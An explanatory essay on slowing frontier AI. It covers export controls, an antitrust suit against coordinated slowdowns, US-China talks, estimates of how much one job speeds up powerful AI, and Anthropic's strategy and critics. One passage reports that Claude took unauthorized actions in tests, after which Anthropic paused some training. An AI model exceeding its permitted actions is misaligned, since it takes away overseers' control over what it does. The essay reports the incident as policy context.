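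Customers can switch models much faster than the frontier moves. In 2026 an American export-control letter required a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts. People who lose access to a closed model can download an open-weight one, since its developer has published the files. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Many of them are Chinese, and no government can recall them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

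Fear of losing their place to competitors also discourages companies from promising to stop alone. Anthropic once committed to slowing down or stopping if it couldn't show that a model's risks were low enough. It has since dropped that commitment, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Limits that apply to everyone remove the reason for this fear, because no leading company loses its place if all of them stop at the same time. A US law can do this for American companies, but covering the rest would require an agreement with China.

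### The lawsuit against slowing down together

On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of four frontier AI companies endorsed a slower pace, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would leave subscribers with worse products than competition would have. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

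A company may legally slow down alone, but it bears all the losses itself and a rival may overtake it. If it first makes sure that its rivals will slow down too, it risks breaking antitrust law. The complaint cites as evidence of coordination a July statement in which employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They were explaining why they wanted the government to act.

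The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and four executives saying similar things on the same day may not be enough. If they prove one, safety may be a poor defense. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. The case still worries at least one of the antitrust specialists whose anonymous opinions appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the specialists opposed an exemption for AI companies, partly because industries have often used safety as an excuse to limit competition. But many wanted the government to explain what the law allows, for example by answering companies' questions about a specific plan before they carry it out.

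The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. Antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and these companies have many millions of subscribers, so cautious lawyers will probably advise executives not to discuss timetables with rivals. Sharing safety test results may carry less legal risk. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

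Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety, while Altman said this work need not wait for one. Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A law that required all companies to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying the government and wouldn't need to agree on anything among themselves. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for such rules.

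### What governments do when they hear that AI is decisive

In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year the US Congress created a National Security Commission on AI, which reported in 2021 that the United States was unprepared to compete and recommended much more spending on research. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which provided about $50 billion for chip factories and research. These events look like a race that each side's fears helped to start, though the CHIPS Act also responded to a chip shortage that had stopped car factories during the pandemic.

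Chinese policy fits the idea of a race to superintelligence less well. China's national programs aim mainly to put AI to use in factories, hospitals and public services, according to Chan. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also describes a strategy of open models and rapid deployment. Mobilization can also be wasteful. AI Frontiers suggests that the chip controls may have signaled to China's leaders that data centers were important, leading state-owned firms to buy chips for political reasons. By some press accounts, up to 80% of China's AI chips were sitting unused in 2025. If the controls caused some of that buying, they led to more chip purchases without much progress in AI, though AI Frontiers calls the evidence weak.

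In the autumn of 2026, concern about AI led to talks between the United States and China. In September, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterward that some "joint guardrails" were needed but didn't say what they were, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to Voice of America, the American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

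These talks have not limited anyone's AI development, and Trump was also rejecting calls for regulation at home and describing efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Still, the talks show that alarming a government doesn't always make it race. Its response may depend on whether it fears that a rival will control a powerful technology, which is a reason to hurry, or that nobody will control it, which is a reason to talk to the rival. One autumn of diplomacy is too little evidence to confirm this, and a government can easily have both fears at once.

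### When the fear of backfiring stops good policy

Opponents can say that almost any limit on AI helps China. If officials always accept this argument, they will reject even limits that would work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the advantage of being first in AI probably won't last long, so a country that gives up safety rules to stay ahead gets little in return. This is a good reply to people who think every month of the lead matters, but it is less convincing if a lead of a few months could be decisive once AI is doing most of the research.

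Companies also have financial reasons to favor particular versions of the argument. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before export controls shut it out. He may be right that the controls helped his Chinese competitors, but he also has a financial interest in selling more chips. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls protect democracies' advantage in computing power. The controls also handicap some of Anthropic's competitors. In 2026 the company said that "you can't do safety from second place", an argument that would justify staying at the frontier under almost any circumstances. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, later accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

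The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

An argument can be self-serving and still be correct. One way to test whether an objection is sincere is to ask whether the person making it would support a version of the policy that fixes the problem. Someone who opposes an American pause because China would continue should support a pause that includes China and that both countries can verify. If they oppose that too, China continuing was not their real objection.

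### What makes a policy more likely to backfire?

A limit is more likely to backfire when developers can easily replace the thing it restricts. Rules based on computing power weaken over time because developers can replace computing power with better methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. After three years, it would take about 3,700 chips at the lowest rate, which inspectors might still find, and a single chip at the highest. Lawmakers can lower the threshold as methods improve, but the rule will eventually fail unless they also slow research into better methods.

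Cheating is a risk even when no substitute exists. Export controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a buyer ships it on through a third country, and stop people from renting the same computing power online. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. If officials can't detect violations, the controls mostly restrain developers who were willing to obey them, who are often the more careful ones.

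The safest limits on development cover everyone who could take over the work, or end before anyone has time to do so. A single company's pause should be shorter than its lead over competitors, while a national pause can last longer if officials use the time to negotiate with other countries. Ending a limit gradually also reduces the danger of a compute overhang.

Some rules hardly slow development, so they shift little of it to rivals. A company that has to report accidents, or let outsiders test a model before its release, loses some time and money but has little reason to abandon the American market. Such rules are unlikely to delay AI by years, but they are also unlikely to speed it up, and the information they produce could help governments decide whether a stricter limit is worth the risk.

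## How much can one decision change when powerful AI arrives?

A law can shift AI development by months, and a company-wide pause perhaps by weeks. Most people who worry about acceleration face smaller decisions, such as whether to take a job or give a talk, and nobody could ever observe the effect of one of those. A person can still estimate it by splitting it into parts:

shift in arrival date = time worked × responsiveness × share of labor × company's share × fraction not otherwise done

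Time worked counts only the days before powerful AI arrives, since later work can't bring it forward. Responsiveness is how much progress speeds up when research labor increases. With a responsiveness of 0.4, 1% more labor makes progress 0.4% faster. The share of labor is the fraction of their company's research that the person does, and the company's share is the fraction of all frontier progress that the company makes. The last factor depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the work if the person declined it.

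Suppose somebody spends two years as a researcher at a frontier AI company. They do a thousandth of its research, the company produces 30% of frontier progress, and without them half of their work would have gone undone. With a responsiveness of 0.4, the sum is

730 days × 0.4 × 1/1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.044 days

so powerful AI arrives about an hour earlier. All of these numbers are illustrative.

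### What an hour is worth

Suppose also that delaying powerful AI by a year would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. An hour's delay would then cut it by about one in a million. With 8.3 billion people alive, that would prevent roughly 10,000 deaths on average, so even a tiny shift in the date could matter.

But about 7,000 people die in an average hour, so if advanced AI would prevent most of those deaths, bringing it forward by an hour would do nearly as much good as harm.

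The same arithmetic applies to any good the person does. Suppose the company's safety work lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point over those two years. If the researcher also does a thousandth of that work, and half of their contribution would otherwise have gone undone, they lower the risk by five in a million, about four times the harm from the hour. One of the eleven experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* argued similarly that speeding up capabilities is bad, but one engineer usually has little effect on them, and helping a company do better safety research can easily outweigh it. The benefit is larger in this example only because we assumed that the safety work succeeds. If it lowers the risk by a tenth of a point instead, the harm is more than twice the benefit.

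### From an office worker to a founder

Changing the inputs changes the answer enormously. These are invented figures for six people:

| Person | Calculation | AI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker, two years | 730 × 0.4 × 1/20,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 | About a minute |
| Ordinary researcher, two years | 730 × 0.4 × 1/1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 | About an hour |
| Funder who pays 1/200 of a company's costs for a year | 365 × 1 × 1/200 × 0.3 × 0.2 | Two and a half hours |
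| Speaker who draws ten people into ordinary research jobs, half of whom would have come anyway | 5 × 1 hour | Five hours |
| Exceptional researcher, two years | 730 × 0.4 × 1/50 × 0.3 × 0.7 | A little over a day |
| Founder, first five years of a leading company | 1,825 × 1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.1 | Eight weeks |

Responsiveness is 1 for the funder and the founder because money buys chips as well as labor. The founder's result depends almost entirely on the 0.1 figure, which assumes that most of the company's staff and investment would otherwise have gone to its rivals. If the new company also frightens those rivals into hurrying, 0.1 is too low. The speaker's result could be negative, since a talk may persuade some people to leave the field or vote for limits on it.

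Some office jobs don't belong in the table's top row. Another expert in *Anonymous advice* singled out raising money for an AI company, or creating hype about its results, as work that greatly increases capabilities while teaching few skills useful for safety. A successful fundraiser is closer to the funder in the table than to someone who runs the payroll.

The experts disagree more about exceptional researchers. One warned that AI talent is extremely concentrated, so the best people produce a large part of all progress by themselves. Another imagined an employee whose stroke of genius would bring AGI six months sooner, more than 4,000 times the ordinary researcher's hour, and advised that person to keep the idea from their employer.

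Some historical evidence suggests that a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the examples of the transformer and a correction to the rule developers used for balancing a model's size against the amount of text they trained it on. OpenAI published the old rule in 2020, and DeepMind published the correction in 2022. For two years, nobody publicly corrected a mistake that wasted a great deal of money, even though many capable researchers had good reason to look for it. So when one researcher doesn't make a discovery, another won't always make it soon after. But teams made both discoveries, so even in these cases it is hard to credit any one member with months of progress.

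A researcher can also have more effect by publishing a useful method than by keeping it inside the company. If every developer can use the method, the company's 30% share no longer limits the effect, which may be about three times as large. Frontier companies take this seriously. When an outside group investigated how fast Anthropic was progressing, the company removed information that it said "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

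### Which of these numbers does anyone know?

People know how long they plan to work, but not how much of that time will come before powerful AI. They can estimate their share of their company's work from the size of its staff, but the estimate could be far off because some colleagues achieve much more than others. The company's share of AI progress is mostly a guess. Benchmarks can rank companies' models, but they don't measure how much each company contributed when companies copy one another.

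Responsiveness has at least been the subject of some modeling. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. In the formula, doubling the labor alone makes progress 46% faster, doubling the chips alone makes it 37% faster, and doubling both doubles the speed. The formula covers only software, but models also improve because companies train them with more chips. If software accounts for about 70% of all progress, the responsiveness of overall progress to labor is the formula's 0.55 times 0.7, or roughly 0.4. Both the 0.55 and the 0.7 are judgments rather than measurements.

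The fraction of the work that would not otherwise be done is the hardest input to estimate. Suppose this fraction, the responsiveness and the two shares might each be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and a reasonable range for the ordinary researcher is seven minutes to nine and a half hours, a factor of nine either way. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the range is from under a minute to three and a half days.

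### Would somebody else do it?

One expert in *Anonymous advice* tried to estimate how little one more person adds. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge that group by 1/6,000. Companies already had billions of dollars in incentives to advance capabilities, and the expert expected a safety-minded researcher to do much more good by learning the field and influencing its norms.

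In the worked example, the researcher does 1/1,000 of the work at a company responsible for 30% of the progress, which is about 1/3,300 of the frontier. This is within a factor of two of the expert's 1/6,000, so the expert's argument is consistent with the calculation but leaves out multiplying by two years and by the stakes. The 1/6,000 figure also includes many academics whose papers have little to do with frontier models, so it probably understates the share of someone who trains those models.

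Others say that even this small share disappears, because the company will fill the post with somebody else. That was Halberstadt's reason for telling people to stop turning down safety jobs. 80,000 Hours considers it a weak argument when people use it to excuse a harmful job. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, in which case another qualified applicant increases the total amount of work. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in the decision. (Whether a person should do harmful work that someone else would do anyway is also a moral question.)

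Economics can make the disagreement more precise. When one more researcher enters the market, pay falls very slightly. Companies hire a few more people at the lower pay, while some other researchers choose different careers. Let *D* be the percentage by which companies increase hiring when pay falls by 1%, and *S* the percentage by which the supply of researchers shrinks. Total employment then rises by

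*D* / (*D* + *S*)

for each person who enters. If *D* and *S* are equal, the answer is one half, as in the worked example. If each company has a fixed number of posts, *D* is zero and the newcomer only displaces someone else, as Halberstadt says. If talent is so scarce that higher pay attracts hardly anyone new, *S* is close to zero and nearly all of the newcomer's work is additional, which is closer to 80,000 Hours' view.

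Two sudden movements of scientists show how different the results can be. After the Soviet Union collapsed, hundreds of its mathematicians moved to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (George Borjas and Kirk Doran, 2012) found that Americans who worked on the same subjects as the newcomers then published less. The newcomers' work filled the gap, but there was no sign that they greatly increased the total amount of mathematics. Universities had few extra posts, so *D* was small.

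The chemists who fled Nazi Germany had the opposite effect. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, 2014) found that American patents rose by 31% in the chemists' fields, compared with similar fields. Most of the gain came from other people they attracted to those fields. When that happens, the fraction not otherwise done can be greater than 1.

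Frontier AI companies are growing quickly and can create posts for people they want, so they resemble the second case more than the first. But their researchers also compete for chips to run experiments, much as the mathematicians competed for university posts. Neither study covers AI, and a value near one half seems about the best estimate anyone can make for an ordinary researcher. It should be higher for an exceptional one. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that when an eminent life scientist died unexpectedly, their co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover, so nobody had fully taken the scientist's place.

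### Ideas, data and chips

One person's work matters more if AI improves mainly through better methods than if it improves mainly through more chips. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms and not only from more computing power, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He said Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than outsiders had assumed. He still regards computing power as an important foundation for AI research.

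Estimates of the speed of this progress differ widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly reduction at 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025, compared with about three times in an older study. MIRI's figure is higher than the older one partly because it includes training after pretraining, and because it tracks whichever model reaches a given level of ability with the least training compute, even if other models reached that level earlier.

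People who work on efficiency can also use the sixfold figure to estimate their effect. At that rate, ordinary progress makes training 1% cheaper about every two days, so someone who finds a 1% saving that the whole frontier adopts has moved it forward by two days at most. The ordinary researcher's hour of speedup corresponds to a saving of about 0.02%. If somebody else would have found the same saving before powerful AI arrived, finding it earlier speeds up that arrival only through whatever extra research the cheaper training paid for in the meantime.

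Much of the improvement comes from routine work on training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their models were tiny by current standards, and companies keep their best data private. But the result suggests that somebody who cleans training text may speed up AI as much as somebody who designs a new architecture, even if the person cleaning text doesn't worry about that effect.

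### How six weeks become three days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

In the model, AI development is a loop. People and AI agents use chips to run experiments and find better algorithms. Those algorithms, together with computing power for training, produce a stronger AI, which then does more of the research. Larsen and Dean (2026) explain in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a measure can slow this process only by reducing an input (training compute, experiment compute, or human or automated labor) or by making companies use the inputs less efficiently.

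Anthropic's six-week delay holds back one large training run, but research continues. Its staff and agents can keep running experiments, so they should have better algorithms when pretraining begins in January than they had in November. They can also keep improving existing models. The delay therefore has about 6% of the effect of stopping everything for six weeks, though Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

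A delay inside the loop has a much larger effect. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The lost time adds up because the wait applies to every new model, but the total is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

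| Measure | Delay in the AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run (Lifland) | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days until superintelligence |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 (Larsen and Dean) | About a year until AI research accelerates sharply |

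These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts of different milestones. The AI Futures Project wants a far longer slowdown under an international agreement, so its members may be quick to notice how little a voluntary measure achieves. But the basic reason for the small number is easy to follow and doesn't depend on their policy views.

A delay of two or three days is also not negligible in the worked example's terms. If a year's delay lowers extinction risk by one percentage point, a delay of two and a half days would save more than half a million expected lives. Nearly 60 of the illustrative researchers would each have to refuse jobs for two years to cause the same delay.

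### Does one person matter less when AI does research?

OpenAI says its AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers work, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. Taken literally, people do only a quarter of the labor, so the illustrative researcher's share falls from 1/1,000 to 1/4,000, and the hour becomes 16 minutes.

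That is probably too simple, because the agents still need direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to train a larger model. It also predicts that bottlenecks will keep overall progress slower than measures such as the number of experiments suggest. The agents are also much better at some jobs than others. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeeded at 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those in writing the complex code that runs finished models.

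If each researcher directs a similar number of agents, each one's share of the total is still 1/1,000, but the agents change how easily the company can manage without any one researcher. The company can't quickly copy a researcher, but it can give that researcher's agents and chips to a colleague the same afternoon. For people who mainly carry out experiments, this lowers the fraction of their work that would go undone without them. People who are unusually good at choosing experiments may become harder to replace, because they now direct far more work.

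METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report to mean that AI could be improving itself with little human help in less than a year. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent this, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

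Not everyone accepts that AI is the main cause. Tadepalli argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips, and that counting those chips separately brings AI's share of the speedup below half. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have had the same speedup as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused it. The public data fit this explanation well, but METR also saw internal evidence that outsiders can't check.

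The effect of speeding AI up today depends on why AI research is accelerating. If AI itself is causing the acceleration, someone who brings progress forward by an hour also brings the AI helpers forward by an hour, so the lead stays at an hour. If the cause is that companies keep adding chips, the lead shrinks, because once progress is twice as fast, others need only half an hour to make the same progress. The time left to work may also shrink. If powerful AI arrives in one year instead of two, the illustrative researcher has only 365 days to speed it up, which halves the effect.

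Decisions about chips, by contrast, are becoming more important. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that as AI improves, a company or country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. In 2021, a company that wanted twice as much research had to find twice as many researchers. Companies can increasingly rent or build more data centers instead, which gives the people who finance and allocate computing power some of the influence that scarce researchers used to have.

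## Should people who fear AI work at the companies that build it?

Some of the people who most fear advanced AI help to build it. They usually reason that somebody will build it anyway, so it should be somebody careful. Founders apply this reasoning to a whole company, and employees to a single job. It can be right for one and wrong for the other, because a harmful company may still offer jobs that do good, and a company that does good overall may have jobs that mostly speed up AI.

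### Why a careful company might want to be in front

Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In 2021 he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic. Amodei writes that they hoped a company that built AI carefully could lower the risk from its rivals' AI as well as its own.

To do that, the argument goes, the company needs models about as strong as anybody's. Its researchers can then study dangerous behavior in the systems where it first appears. Rivals and officials pay more attention to a company that customers and job candidates want. And a company with a lead has time to pause if it finds something wrong.

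There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly because they want Anthropic to hire them. 80,000 Hours gives a more visible example. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy on the safeguards it would need for more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year. The British government was also asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic may not deserve all the credit.

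It is less clear that Anthropic could use a lead to stop. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes the company's apparent plan as racing to the strongest AI it can control, then using its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month.

A strong competitor also makes the others hurry. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's place in the race with a rough estimate that a fast race might go well 80% of the time if Anthropic wins and 60% if somebody else does. Staying in the race brings that 20-point advantage only if Anthropic wins. If it has a one-in-three chance of winning, its presence raises the chance of a good outcome by a third of that advantage, or about 6.7 percentage points. If the extra competition lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than that, whoever wins, the world would be safer without Anthropic, unless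 its rivals copy enough of its safety practices to make up for it.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. By Zarkesh's account, it later came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as desirable.

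Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but, out of caution, kept it for research, and so gave up the chance to reach the public before OpenAI's ChatGPT. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. Some early investors seem to have believed that the company had promised not to push the frontier. In his 2025 essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that if Anthropic made such a promise and broke it, people should trust its other safety promises less. But he thinks the company was genuinely reluctant to push the frontier, and that giving up that reluctance is different from breaking a promise.

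Anthropic's one explicit promise to stop was in its 2023 policy, which committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment in a new version on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the main justification as a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what every frontier developer does and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that if a careful developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

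Anthropic had less careful rivals in 2023 too, so this reason was just as good when it made the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person account of the policy's goals, describes the hope behind the promise, which was that if politicians came to care about AI risk, they would treat companies' voluntary practices as the minimum for new laws. This was a reasonable approach, since a practice can influence a law even if the company is free to abandon it. But a promise that a company can withdraw when competition becomes too strong gives little protection when stopping would be expensive.

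### Two critics in November 2026

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained AI to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team before quitting in about August 2026. In the letter, Zarkesh argues that employees who think their company will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to give up a safety measure that might let a rival overtake it.

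Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has significantly sped up the race by advancing the state of the art itself, giving Chinese companies stronger models to copy through distillation, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. Zarkesh is even more concerned about Anthropic's effect on cooperation. Anthropic defends its speed partly by saying that it can't trust others to lead. Its staff would find that speed harder to justify if they came to think better of OpenAI, so they have a reason to go on thinking badly of OpenAI.

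OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which companies usually keep secret. Companies could use these figures to agree on a common speed limit, and Zarkesh calls the disclosure a "true olive branch". Such a limit might suit OpenAI better than its rivals, and the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will be able to find a reasonable objection to every possible limit and won't notice when its real objection is that it would lose its lead.

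Zarkesh doesn't estimate how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of Anthropic, and Anthropic's rivals had commercial reasons to automate their research anyway. The accusation about cooperation will be easier to check. Amodei now asks for limits that would apply to every company. If a workable limit would end Anthropic's lead, outsiders can see whether the company supports it.

The other critic was Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who posts as So8res. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he is unsure whether someone may build a technology that threatens everybody because others would build it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He cites a September interview as an example of failing in that duty. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly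 believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon, who had just resigned, and said that Coxon was mainly worried about other companies. Coxon denied this almost immediately.

Soares's criticism is hard for Anthropic to dismiss because he doesn't ask it to drop out of the race alone. Amodei says he wants governments to slow the whole industry. A plain "yes" on television would have been a small sacrifice for him compared with a training delay, and it might have made voters more willing to support the laws he wants.

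### Amodei's defense

In October Amodei had answered a similar list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode. Calvin pointed to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, its in-house chip design team, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its abandoned promise to pause. Amodei called the first three ordinary business, and said the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety that year far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. He said the company had supported California's AI safety law when regulation was politically risky, blocked biological questions so strictly that it lost business, and delayed the release of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had other reasons that left it little choice.

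Anthropic's choices are fairly good evidence that it will give up revenue for safety, but it is harder to tell whether it would give up its place at the frontier. After Claude took unauthorized actions in tests, the company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Anthropic then delayed its next model by six weeks, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). It has also begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Amodei compares to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

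Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China allows. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal.

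Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, has been more specific about when he would stop. A reader quotes him in the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* as saying, only for himself, that he would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause might persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they might laugh it off and carry on.

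Outsiders have trouble verifying even the pauses that do happen. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell Anthropic's six-week delay from the normal gap between two training runs. Another answered that someone would blow the whistle if the company were faking it. Whistleblowing works as a safeguard only if the company employs people who would notice the deception and care enough to report it.

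### Which jobs are the problem?

80,000 Hours recommends considering jobs aimed directly at preventing a catastrophe, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. Most other jobs at AI companies mainly speed up AI. The recommended jobs include safety research, some policy work, designing the rules for releasing new models, and information security, since an engineer who stops thieves from stealing a model may keep it away from a less careful developer.

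80,000 Hours allows exceptions to its rule of thumb against such work. Alignment research may speed AI up and still lower the risk overall. Helping an unusually responsible company get ahead might keep careless ones out, but only if such a company exists. A junior employee may also learn enough to do much more good later. 80,000 Hours regards the chance to change a company's culture from within as a possible bonus, but a poor main reason for taking a job.

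80,000 Hours last revised this advice substantially in August 2024 and had not replaced it by March 2026. Part of it is out of date. It describes work on models after pretraining as less likely to speed up transformative AI than work on making models larger, but companies have since made some of their biggest gains by training pretrained models to reason at length. Someone who chose to work on models after pretraining in 2024 because it seemed less harmful may have ended up in one of the fastest-moving parts of the field.

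#### What the advisers said

Before first publishing the review in 2023, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven answered anonymously. Their advice depended heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Advice |
|---|---|
| Publishing new capabilities, or showing them off | Unacceptable, according to one adviser; probably harmful but not obviously so, according to another |
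| Making large models cheaper to train | Avoid it unless it clearly helps alignment or comes with careful safeguards, even if it would help your career |
| Capabilities research that a cautious team keeps secret | Sometimes acceptable, if the team would notice that its system was unsafe and hold it back |
| A junior job taken to learn | Probably worthwhile, though one adviser added that you should keep friends who worry about AI |
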